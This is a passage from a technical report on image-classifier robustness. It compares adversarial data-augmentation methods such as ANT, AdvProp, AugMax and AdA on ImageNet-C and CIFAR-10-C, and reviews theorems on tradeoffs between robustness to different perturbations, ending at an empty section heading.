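Scores on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C therefore measure different things for these methods. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that they do not use the dataset as its designers intended, and say it is unsurprising that their networks beat methods trained without the corruptions. PAT and RLAT need no corrupted images for training, so their scores are still some evidence of robustness to unforeseen corruptions, although Kireev and colleagues did use corrupted images to choose the budgets. RLAT improved accuracy on ImageNet-100-C by 1.3 points.

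## Data augmentation chosen to be as hard as possible

In Kireev and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, random augmentation with AugMix helped more than RLAT, and using both helped most. Several research groups have combined the two approaches more closely. They keep a varied augmentation scheme but let an adversary choose some of its settings, such as the noise distribution, the blend proportions or the exact form of a distortion.

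### Random choice and worst-case choice

Let $c_\phi(x)$ be the image $x$ after an alteration with settings $\phi$. Random augmentation draws the settings from a distribution $\beta$ and minimizes the average loss. The adversarial version searches the set $\Phi_\beta$ of settings that $\beta$ can produce for the one with the highest loss and trains on it, which gives it the same min-max form as Robey and colleagues' training.

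Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, give a theoretical reason to prefer the worst case. Suppose the corruptions that a model will meet in use follow an unknown distribution $\alpha$, and $\beta$ can produce all of them. Then for every image

$$E_{\phi\sim\alpha}\left[L(\theta,\,c_\phi(x),\,y)\right]\;\le\;\max_{\phi\in\Phi_\beta} L(\theta,\,c_\phi(x),\,y),$$

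so a low worst-case loss in training guarantees a low average loss in use. Random augmentation gives a weaker guarantee. If some corruptions are up to $M$ times as common in use as in training, the average loss in use can be up to $M$ times the training average. For example, a scheme that heavily blurs one training image in 100 gives a network little reason to learn about blur, even if the camera later blurs every picture.

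The guarantee assumes that the augmentations cover every future corruption, that none of them changes the correct label, and that the search finds the true maximum. Real methods only partly meet these conditions. Calian and colleagues also show that idealized versions of both approaches reach zero error, given unlimited data and a model capable of perfect accuracy. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the adversary helps in practice.

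### A learned noise distribution

Rusak and colleagues let an adversary choose the distribution of random noise. They had found that ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C and that well-tuned Gaussian noise raised it, so they gave the adversary much less freedom than a pixel attack has. In their method, adversarial noise training (ANT), a small generator network $g_\phi$ turns Gaussian random numbers $z$ into noise:

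$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\; E_{(x,y)\sim D}\; E_{z\sim N(0,I)}\left[L(\theta,\,x+g_\phi(z),\,y)\right],\qquad \lVert g_\phi(z)\rVert_2=\varepsilon .$$

The generator can only change how often noise values of each size occur. It processes each pixel separately and does not receive the image, so it cannot produce a pattern tailored to a particular photograph.

Rusak and colleagues train the classifier and the generator in turns. Half of the images in each batch are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator, and 20% have noise from earlier generators, so that the classifier doesn't forget how to handle it. At regular intervals, they also train a new generator from scratch, in case the old one keeps targeting a weakness that training has already fixed.

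The learned noise was much more harmful than Gaussian noise. The median length of noise needed to cause an error in an ordinary ResNet-50 was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 16.2 for learned noise. After ANT, the median for Gaussian noise rose to 136.7, compared with 74.8 after Gaussian augmentation.

The adversary added much less on the other corruptions. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.2% with ordinary training, 49.4% with Gaussian augmentation and 51.1% with ANT, while clean accuracy stayed at about 76%. Without the three noise corruptions, the scores were 42.3%, 47.1% and 47.7%. Gaussian augmentation therefore raised accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions by 4.8 points, and the adversary raised it by another 0.6. Another version, whose generator could link neighbouring pixels, did better on snow but scored 47.0% on the same 12 corruptions. When Rusak and colleagues left out the noise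 from earlier generators, ANT scored 46.5%, below plain Gaussian augmentation.

### Separate normalization for attacked images

AdvProp keeps the usual pixel attack and changes how the network processes the attacked images. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, argued that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because clean and attacked images produce features with different means and variances. If one batch normalization layer processes both kinds of image, the mean and variance it estimates match neither kind.

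AdvProp passes clean images through the main normalization layers and attacked images through auxiliary ones. Both kinds of image share all the other layers. For each batch, AdvProp generates the attacked images by attacking the network with the auxiliary layers in use, then updates the weights using the sum of the losses on the clean and attacked images.

Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks in sizes from B0 to B7, on ImageNet with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. They also trained all the networks with AutoAugment. AdvProp lowered the mCE at every size, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. It also raised B7's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The table separates the effects of the attacked images and the extra layers.

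| mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Ordinary training | Clean and attacked images, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B6 | 60.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |

Attacked images alone produced about two thirds of the gain in B6 and half of it in B7.

Kireev and colleagues questioned whether AdvProp's extra layers are needed, since plain ℓ∞ training at 1/255 nearly matched AdvProp's average on CIFAR-10-C. Their result supports that doubt for CIFAR-10, except on fog, where AdvProp lost much less accuracy.

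This does not rule out a benefit from separate normalization layers at larger budgets. At 4/255 on ImageNet, adversarial training with shared layers lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which uses separate layers, raised it by 0.4. An attack at 1/255 changes the features less, so separate layers have less of a mismatch to correct. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the small EfficientNet-B0 also had its best clean accuracy at 1/255, while the larger B7 had its best at 4/255. They tested AdvProp with three kinds of attack but not with random noise given its own normalization layers, so their experiments cannot show that the adversary was necessary.

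### The worst blend of random transformations

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, gave the adversary control of one part of AugMix. AugMix makes three altered copies of an image, each with one to three randomly chosen operations, and blends them with the original in random proportions. AugMax still chooses the operations at random but searches for the blend with the highest loss. If $a_i(x)$ is the $i$-th altered copy, the blend is

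$$g(x;m,w)=(1-m)\,x+m\sum_i w_i\,a_i(x),\qquad 0\le m\le 1,\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The adversary adjusts only $m$ and $w$, by gradient ascent. Training minimizes the average of the losses on the clean image and the worst blend, plus AugMix's penalty for predicting differently on altered copies. Because the adversary searches over only four numbers, AugMax trains fairly quickly. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, one pass over the data took 5,264 seconds, compared with 3,622 for AugMix and 37,162 for PGD adversarial training.

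AugMax also needs a special normalization layer to work well, one that normalizes half of the channels separately for each image and the other half with AdvProp's two sets of batch statistics. With this layer, AugMax raised a ResNeXt-29's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 92.1%, compared with 89.1% for AugMix and 71.7% for ordinary training, and clean accuracy stayed at about 96%. On ImageNet, AugMax's corruption accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than AugMix's (35.0% against 34.6%), and clean accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.6%.

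Giving the adversary more control made the results much worse. Wang and colleagues compared several divisions of labour on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18:

| What the adversary chooses | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation scheme or adversary | 78.0 | 48.5 |
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.2 | 62.7 |
| Blend only (AugMax) | 78.5 | 64.0 |
| Strength of each operation, such as the angle of a rotation | 72.4 | 56.9 |
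| Blend and strengths | 56.6 | 38.7 |
| Pixel changes (PGD) | 60.9 | 47.7 |

When the adversary controlled both the blend and the strengths, the network was less accurate on corrupted images than a network trained with neither augmentation nor an adversary. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity. In their plots of an ordinary network's features, PGD examples cluster near the class boundaries, while AugMix examples are spread out but rarely near a boundary.

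### Altering the weights of an image-to-image network

AdversarialAugment (AdA), Calian and colleagues' method, passes each image through a network that normally returns nearly the same image, such as an autoencoder, and makes small changes to that network's weights. These changes can blur the image, shift its colours or leave artefacts across it. DeepAugment does something similar with hand-written random operations. AdA uses PGD to find the weight changes that most increase the classifier's loss:

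$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\,c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\nu\,\lVert\phi_i\rVert_2\ \text{ for every layer } i .$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the vector of weights in layer $i$. With the default $\nu=0.015$, each layer's weight vector can change by at most 1.5% of its length. If the resulting image still differs too much from the original in structural similarity, AdA blends it back towards the original.

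Calian and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. The AdA results below use EDSR, a network built to sharpen low-resolution images.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.2 | 70.6 | 83.0 | 71.4 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training, budget 0.5 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 66.1 | 55.2 |
| AdA | 93.4 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 85.1 |
| AugMix | 96.1 | 87.7 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
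| AugMix and AdA | 96.2 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 94.7 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.4 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA | 94.9 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 93.8 |

AdA improved accuracy on fog and contrast, where ℓ2 training reduced it most. Training on worst cases therefore need not cause those losses if the adversary can make changes other than small pixel perturbations. However, AdA alone did worse than AugMix, and it added only 0.2 points to AugMix and DeepAugment combined.

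AdA helped more on ImageNet, where Calian and colleagues trained on images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. Training with AugMix and DeepAugment together gave a mean corruption error (mCE) of 70.1, and adding AdA with four different image-to-image networks lowered it to 62.9. Clean accuracy fell from 71.6% to 69.3%.

### Coarse perturbations and a visual vocabulary

Herrmann and colleagues introduced pyramid adversarial training in 2021 for vision transformers. Its perturbation is a sum of layers at several scales:

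$$\delta=\sum_{s} m_s\,C(\delta_s).$$

Each value in a coarse $\delta_s$ changes a whole block of pixels, while each value in the finest layer changes one pixel. The function $C$ keeps each layer within a budget, and $m_s$ sets the layer's weight. The adversary can therefore shift the brightness or colour of large areas by more than the small amount a uniform pixel budget allows.

*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) replaces the separate attack on each image with one pyramid perturbation for the whole dataset. It updates the perturbation with gradients that training already computes, which cut training time from 36.5 to 26.6 hours. Accuracy on uncorrupted images rose by up to 2.0 points over ordinary training, compared with 0.6 for the original method with a single attack step. The gain was at most 0.4 points with a training recipe that already reached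 79.8%.

Discrete adversarial training restricts the adversary in another way. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, use an image generator called VQGAN, which divides an image into patches, replaces each patch's code with the nearest of 16,384 stored "visual words" and rebuilds the image from them. Let $Q(x)$ be the rebuilt image. The adversarial image is

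$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=Q\big(x+\alpha\,\nabla_{\hat x}L(\theta,\hat x,y)\big),\qquad \hat x=Q(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The method takes one gradient step in pixel space, and the second pass through VQGAN converts that step into a different choice of visual words. Most of the high-frequency speckle of a normal attack disappears. Mao and colleagues set no budget on the pixel change, because $Q$ keeps the result looking like a natural image.

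They compared the methods on ImageNet with the same vision transformer, whose training recipe already included strong random augmentation:

| | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation only | 79.9 | 54.5 |
| AdvProp | 79.5 | 51.5 |
| Pyramid adversarial training | 81.7 | 45.0 |
| Discrete adversarial training | 81.5 | 44.7 |

The pyramid and discrete methods each lowered the mCE by about 10 points and also raised clean accuracy. AdvProp did less well, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the transformer's lack of batch normalization layers. The discrete method helped an ordinary ResNet-50 much less, lowering its mCE from 76.7 to 74.2. On corrupted images from the COCO dataset, it also raised a YOLOv3 object detector's mean average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects, from 18.4 to 20.6.

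### How much the adversary adds to variety

The best test of the adversary's contribution is to replace its choices with random ones and keep everything else the same. Three of the methods allow a comparison close to this.

| Corruption accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Random choice | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANT, ImageNet-C without noise | 42.3 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| AugMax, CIFAR-10-C | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
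| AugMax, CIFAR-100-C | 46.8 | 65.0 | 66.4 |
| AdA, CIFAR-10-C | 70.6 | 71.7 | 84.5 |

In the AugMax rows, a Wide ResNet used the special normalization layer with both random and worst-case augmentations, so the difference between them excludes the layer's effect. The layer alone improved AugMix by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C, out of AugMax's total advantage of 1.7. Choosing the worst case added the remaining 0.9 points, which is small compared with the 16 points already gained from AugMix and the layer.

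When Rusak and colleagues trained on noise drawn at random from the distributions ANT had learned, accuracy on corruptions other than noise fell only from 47.7% to 47.3%. Much of ANT's small advantage over Gaussian noise may therefore come from the variety of noise its generator produced during training.

An adversary is most useful when the permitted changes are small or when few of them do any damage. If random draws already alter images strongly and in many ways, it adds about a point. AdA appears to contradict this pattern, since the adversary accounts for almost the whole gain, and Calian and colleagues conclude that random sampling is not enough for the most robust models. But their random version changed the weights in a random direction by no more than 1.5%, which probably leaves most images almost unchanged. As in pixel space, a random direction is a poor way to find a damaging change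 when there are more than a million dimensions. DeepAugment makes much larger random changes to similar networks, and it reached 88.1% in the same tests, compared with 84.5% for AdA.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' traffic-sign tests fit this mixed picture, since worst-case search beat random draws in rain but not in snow.

The vision transformer results are harder to interpret. The 10-point gain came on top of strong random augmentation, which suggests that the adversary played a larger role. Mao and colleagues also trained on VQGAN reconstructions without any attack, and this gave the lowest robustness of all the step sizes they tried. Their comparison did not include random visual words or random pyramid noise, so it cannot separate the effect of searching for the worst case from the effect of the new kinds of alteration that these methods make possible.

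### Resemblance between augmentations and test corruptions

A high score on ImageNet-C is less impressive if the training images already looked like the test images. Kireev and colleagues object that augmentation methods are often ad hoc and may overlap substantially with the test corruptions. They see an advantage in ordinary adversarial training because its small pixel attacks are not modelled on any of those corruptions.

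AugMix leaves out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, to avoid overlap with the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that some overlap may remain, because AugMix still includes posterizing, which reduces the number of distinct colour levels and produces images that look similar to strongly JPEG-compressed ones.

Rusak and colleagues bracket any score where training included a corruption from the test, and they also report accuracy without the noise corruptions. They don't bracket the version of ANT with linked pixels, because they consider its noise different enough from the test noise. Their averages cast doubt on that decision, since they imply that this version raised accuracy on the three noises from about 27% to 64%, almost exactly as much as the bracketed version did.

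Removing the suspect noise corruptions partly answers the objection. When Wang and colleagues did this on TinyImageNet-C, accuracy was 24.4% for ordinary training, 35.3% for ANT, 37.6% for AugMix and 38.7% for AugMax. AugMax's lead over AugMix therefore does not depend on noise, though both use the same operations and would benefit equally from any other overlap with the test corruptions.

For AdA, Calian and colleagues measured the overlap directly. They searched for the weight changes that best turned a clean CIFAR-10 image into each corrupted version. EDSR could imitate most of the corruptions closely, with an average structural similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. They present this as evidence that the coverage condition in their theory roughly holds. The close match also makes the benchmark a weak test of how AdA would handle a corruption its networks cannot imitate.

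Snow and brightness are a small test of that kind, because the networks imitated both poorly. AdA still raised accuracy on snow from 75.9% to 87.1%, while accuracy on clean images rose only 2 points. Accuracy on brightness rose 3 points, which the higher clean accuracy could mostly explain.

The ImageNet results are more open to the objection. Adding AdA to AugMix and DeepAugment lowered the average error, but nearly three quarters of that fall came from two corruptions, pixelation (64.2% to 36.3%) and JPEG compression (72.0% to 45.4%). One of AdA's four networks was built to sharpen low-resolution images and another to compress images, so their artefacts may well resemble those corruptions. Resemblance cannot be the whole reason, because DeepAugment uses the same two networks and had contributed to a rise in JPEG error from 55.9% under ordinary training to 72.0%. On fog, adding AdA raised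 the error from 37.5% to 41.0%.

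## Theory of conflicts between robustness to different perturbations

Training that improves accuracy on noise often lowers it on fog and contrast. Researchers call this a tradeoff, which can mean three things. The data may make the conflict unavoidable, so that no classifier could do well on both perturbations. A classifier that does well on both may exist, but learning it may take more data, or a larger or different model, than researchers have used. Or the data and the model may be adequate, but the training method may fail to find that classifier. Only the first kind of conflict would be permanent. Theorists have proved that some conflicts of this kind exist, but their proofs cover simple artificial data and perturbations that an adversary chooses.

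### A dataset on which no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved such a conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1 norm of a change is the sum of its absolute sizes over all the values, so an ℓ1 budget, unlike an ℓ∞ one, lets the adversary change a few values a lot. Their dataset, which Tsipras and colleagues had introduced to study the loss of clean accuracy, has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and $d+1$ features:

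$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $p_0$ is at least one half and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $p_0$ is high, the strong feature $x_0$ alone usually gives the label. Each of the other features is weak, because its noise is much larger than the difference between the classes. But together they are informative, since the sign of their sum matches the label with probability $\Phi(\alpha)$, which is 97.7% when $\alpha=2$.

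With $\alpha=2$ and 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.02. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.04 can move the mean of every weak feature from +0.02 to −0.02, making them all point to the wrong class, but can hardly affect the strong feature. An ℓ1 adversary with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak features, which averages 200, by at most 2. A classifier must therefore rely on the strong feature to resist the ℓ∞ attack and on the weak features to resist the ℓ1 attack.

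Let $R(f;S)$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ when the adversary may choose any change in the set $S$. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem says that for every $f$,

$$\tfrac12\left[R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\right]\ge\tfrac12,$$

where $S_\infty$ has a budget of $2\eta$ and $S_1$ a budget of 2. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an average error of exactly one half, so no classifier can beat it.

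The proof is short. Suppose the strong feature follows the distribution of the positive class and the weak features follow that of the negative class. The input could be a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. The two cases have identical distributions, so nothing in the input can tell them apart. Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that $f$ answers +1 on such inputs, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it answers +1 when the two kinds of feature are the other way round. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

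$$\tfrac12(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+})\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-}),$$

which add up to 1.

The theorem assumes nothing about the model, the training method or the amount of training data, so it describes a conflict forced by the data. It does depend on the exact distribution and budgets. In another setting, with an ℓ∞ budget of $1.5\eta$ and an ℓ1 budget of 3, Tramèr and Boneh found a classifier whose error is at most 35% even when the adversary may pick either attack for each input:

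$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}\left(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\right).$$

Taking the sign of $x_0$ limits how much an ℓ1 attack can achieve by changing that feature. No linear classifier does better than chance at these budgets, so the conflict here comes from the choice of model. But if the adversary can combine part of each budget in one attack, no classifier of any kind does better than chance.

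Tramèr and Boneh also proved a near-conflict between ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or translations. In their model, the features form a grid, the strong feature is normally distributed around $y$, and the spatial adversary can move it to any of $N$ positions. The average error of any classifier is then at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N=49$. With $\alpha=2$ and at least 200 weak features, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

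The theorem is a poor model of real translations. Moving its strong feature hides one number among 48 similar ones. Shifting a photograph moves the whole object and keeps its pixels in the same arrangement, so a network can recognize the pattern in its new place.

### Why the theorem does not cover common corruptions

The attacks in the proof depend on the label, since they push each example towards the opposite class. Fog and sensor noise do not depend on the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues draw the same distinction when they define random perturbations as statistically independent of the image and the network.

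The conflict in the artificial dataset disappears if the changes are random. Suppose each of the 10,000 weak features moves by 0.04 up or down at random. Their sum typically shifts by about 4, which is negligible compared with its average of 200 and its standard deviation of 100. A random change with an ℓ1 norm of 2 shifts the sum by at most 2. A classifier that uses only the weak features would therefore keep almost all of its 97.7% accuracy under both kinds of random change.

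*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proves that accuracy against the worst perturbations in a set can't exceed accuracy against random perturbations from the same set. A proof that worst-case accuracy must be low therefore doesn't limit accuracy under random corruption.

Photographs also differ from the artificial data in how much a perturbation changes. In Tramèr and Boneh's dataset, the ℓ∞ attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. A person can usually recognize the object in a noisy or moderately foggy photograph, so at least one classifier, human vision, handles both. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proves a formal version of this point. It measures changes on a scale that takes the locations of the other classes into account, so that any change that turns an input into one with a different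 label has a size above 1. The true labelling is then robust to every change of size 1 or less, so learning it doesn't conflict with being robust to those changes.

When people can still recognize the corrupted images, the data are therefore unlikely to make a conflict unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh did not claim otherwise, and they left the relation between their results and common corruptions for further work.

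### What training against two attacks costs in practice

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks against several attacks at once. One version of their method runs every attack on each training image and keeps the most damaging result. On CIFAR-10, they used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Worse of the two for each image |
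|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Trained against ℓ1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Trained against both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Networks trained against both attacks were about 5 points less accurate than specialized networks on the ℓ∞ attack and 4 points less accurate on the ℓ1 attack. These losses are far smaller than the total conflict in the theorem. The networks trained against both attacks also had 100% accuracy on the training set, so they made errors only on new images. That suggests a shortage of data more than a lack of model capacity, though it doesn't rule out some conflict forced by the data.

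Other results suggest that the conflict can come from the training method. Tramèr and Boneh noticed an easy solution that a model trained on both ℓ∞ attacks and rotations and translations had not learned. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a classifier could check for them and pass the image to a model trained against that type of attack. By their figures, this would give an average accuracy of about 77% across the two attacks, compared with 73.0% from training on both.

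On MNIST, networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks learned to threshold the pixels. This leaves an attacker with no useful gradient, so gradient-based attacks can make a network look more robust than it is. The network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks had 78.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack that uses gradients but 14.0% under one that does not. The best network trained against all three types of attack had only 52.4% accuracy when each image was scored on the strongest attack against it.

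Better training can reduce the conflict, though it has not removed it. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that alternating between attacks during training was critical for a good balance, but its best method still fell short of specialized models in all but one setting. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) tested random rotations and translations, which are closer to natural corruptions than worst-case ones, and found that robustness to them fell steadily as the pixel budget in adversarial training grew. Gradually making both the pixel perturbations and the spatial changes harder during training improved robustness to both, so the training method caused at least part of the loss. The paper's formal proposition concerns inputs built from an error-correcting code rather than photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of at most $4/\sqrt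 d$.

### Measured transfer between attacks

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well training against one attack protects against others. They trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 attacks of five types: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic deformation and a JPEG attack, which alters the numbers that JPEG compression stores. They trained separate networks against each attack at a range of maximum perturbation sizes.

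Training against strong elastic deformation generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks and lowered it against every other type. ℓ2 training did slightly worse than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks but better against all the others. This fits Kireev and colleagues' later finding that ℓ2 training has a small advantage on common corruptions.

Comparisons like these depend heavily on the budgets. Kang and colleagues deliberately chose a narrower, mismatched set of budgets and showed that it made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than in the full comparison. They therefore recommended testing each attack at budgets ranging from one that barely affects accuracy to one that greatly reduces it, and drew only conclusions that did not depend on how budgets were matched across attacks.

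Kang and colleagues trained each network against only one attack, so their results show that robustness can fail to transfer, but they don't rule out that a single network could have learned to resist both. The results also aren't direct evidence about ImageNet-C's elastic distortion and JPEG compression, because the researchers searched for the changes that would most mislead the network.

### Later theorems

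The theorem closest to covering fog and contrast is about colour changes, which also alter the whole image smoothly. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) analyses small changes, for which the loss is approximately linear. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, an ℓ2 adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. An adversary restricted to colour changes can use only the part of $g$ that lies in the colour directions.

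They assume that classifying the image requires $g$ to satisfy $\langle g,u\rangle\ge C$ for some useful direction $u$. The shortest gradient that does so has length $C/\lVert u\rVert_2$. If the network must also ignore colour changes completely, $g$ can have no component in the colour directions, and its length must be at least

$$\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u,V)}=\frac{C}{\lVert u\rVert_2\sin\vartheta},$$

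where $V$ is the set of colour directions and $\vartheta$ is the angle between $u$ and $V$. At 45 degrees, the gradient has to be 41% longer, which makes the network more sensitive to small ℓ2 attacks. This is a conflict forced by the task, provided that the useful direction lies partly in the colour directions.

The part of the gradient $g$ in the colour directions can't be longer than $g$ itself, so training that shortens $g$ also limits that part. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adversarial training makes a network worse on colour changes than ordinary training does. It also doesn't cover thick fog, because its linear approximation holds only for small changes.

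In experiments on CIFAR-100, Xie, He and Fang found a severe conflict between ℓ∞ attacks and a colour attack. One earlier method for training on both had 25.5% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 2.9% under the colour attack, while another had 4.7% and 30.3%. Their own method, which predicts the type of attack and sends the image through parts of the network trained for that type, reached 13.6% and 37.4%. This better balance suggests that using the same parts of the network for both attacks caused some of the conflict.

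Several other theorems compare clean accuracy with accuracy under attack, rather than comparing two perturbations. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies two classes with normally distributed features and equal noise in every direction. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier on clean data is also the most robust to ℓ2 attacks. If one class is rarer, the most accurate and most robust classifiers differ, whatever the model or the amount of data. In the paper's example, the rare class makes up 20% of the data, its mean is 1, the other class's mean is −1, and the attack can move an input by up to 0.5. The paper's formula then gives a best threshold for predicting the rare class of 0.69 on clean data and 1.39 under attack.

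*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for some mixtures, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyzes misleading features and finds that ℓ∞ perturbations can help or hurt distribution robustness.

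Theory also supports the other two meanings of "tradeoff", in which the cause is limited data or the training method. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) shows how a robust classifier's error depends on the number of training examples, so too little data can reduce accuracy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a proof that networks remain vulnerable to attack when training barely moves their weights from the starting values. None of these theorems covers the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C.

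### An illustration with coarse and fine features

A small calculation, made for this report and not taken from published work, illustrates how ℓ∞ training might help with noise and hurt with fog. Let the two classes be equally common, and let feature $i$ equal $y\mu_i$ plus independent noise with variance 1. One coarse feature has $\mu=1.5$, and 100 fine features have $\mu=0.15$ each. The fine features together carry as much information as the coarse one, because $100\times0.15^2=1.5^2$.

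A linear classifier answers with the sign of $\sum_i w_ix_i$. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ shifts every feature in the harmful direction, which moves this sum towards the wrong answer by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Accuracy under attack is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\mu_i-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}\right).$$

Since every $\mu_i$ is positive, the numerator obeys

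$$\sum_i w_i\mu_i-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\;\le\;\sum_i|w_i|\max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,0)\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\max(\mu-\varepsilon,0)\rVert_2 .$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Both inequalities become equalities when $w_i=\max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,0)$, so these weights are optimal. Dobriban and colleagues derive the same rule, known as soft thresholding. It reduces the weights of the fine features by a larger proportion than the weight of the coarse one, and at a budget of 0.15 it sets the fine features' weights to zero.

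Each column of the table uses one fixed set of weights while the test data change. Lowering the mean of the coarse feature to 0.5 represents fog, and raising the variance of the fine features to 16 represents noise.

| Accuracy (%), by training budget | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 98.3 | 98.2 | 93.3 |
| ℓ∞ attack with budget 0.15 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| Coarse mean cut to 0.5 ("fog") | 92.1 | 89.7 | 69.1 |
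| Fine variance raised to 16 ("noise") | 76.7 | 80.6 | 93.3 |

The results resemble those on CIFAR-10. A small budget barely reduces clean accuracy, with a modest gain on noise and a modest loss on fog. A large budget increases both the gain and the loss.

In this example, the data make the conflict between robustness to fog and robustness to the strongest attack unavoidable. With a budget of 0.15, the adversary can remove all the information from the fine features. Any classifier that reaches the maximum of 91.1% under that attack must therefore use the coarse feature alone, which gives 69.1% in fog.

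The conflict between fog and noise, however, comes only from using one fixed set of linear weights. Under noise, the average squared value of the fine features rises from about 1 to about 16, which is easy to detect. A classifier could use the ordinary weights when this average is low and the coarse feature alone when it is high. It would score 98.3% on clean data, 92.1% in fog and 93.3% in noise, matching the best result in each of those rows.

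The example fails for ℓ2 training. An ℓ2 adversary moves the sum by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, so accuracy under attack becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\mu_i}{\lVert w\rVert_2}-\varepsilon\right).$$

The budget now subtracts the same amount from the argument of $\Phi$ for every choice of weights, so the best weights remain proportional to $\mu$. Accuracy would stay at 92.1% in fog and 76.7% in noise whatever the budget. Yet in Kireev and colleagues' experiments, ℓ2 training clearly changed accuracy in both fog and noise.

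Unequal noise might explain the difference. If the features have independent noise with variances $\sigma_i^2$, the best weights under an ℓ2 budget are proportional to $\mu_i/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is zero without an adversary and positive with one. Adding $\lambda$ shrinks the weights of low-variance features most. Fine detail in natural images has low variance, so ℓ2 adversarial training could also shift a classifier, at least a linear one, towards coarse features.

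## Whether one model has achieved both kinds of robustness

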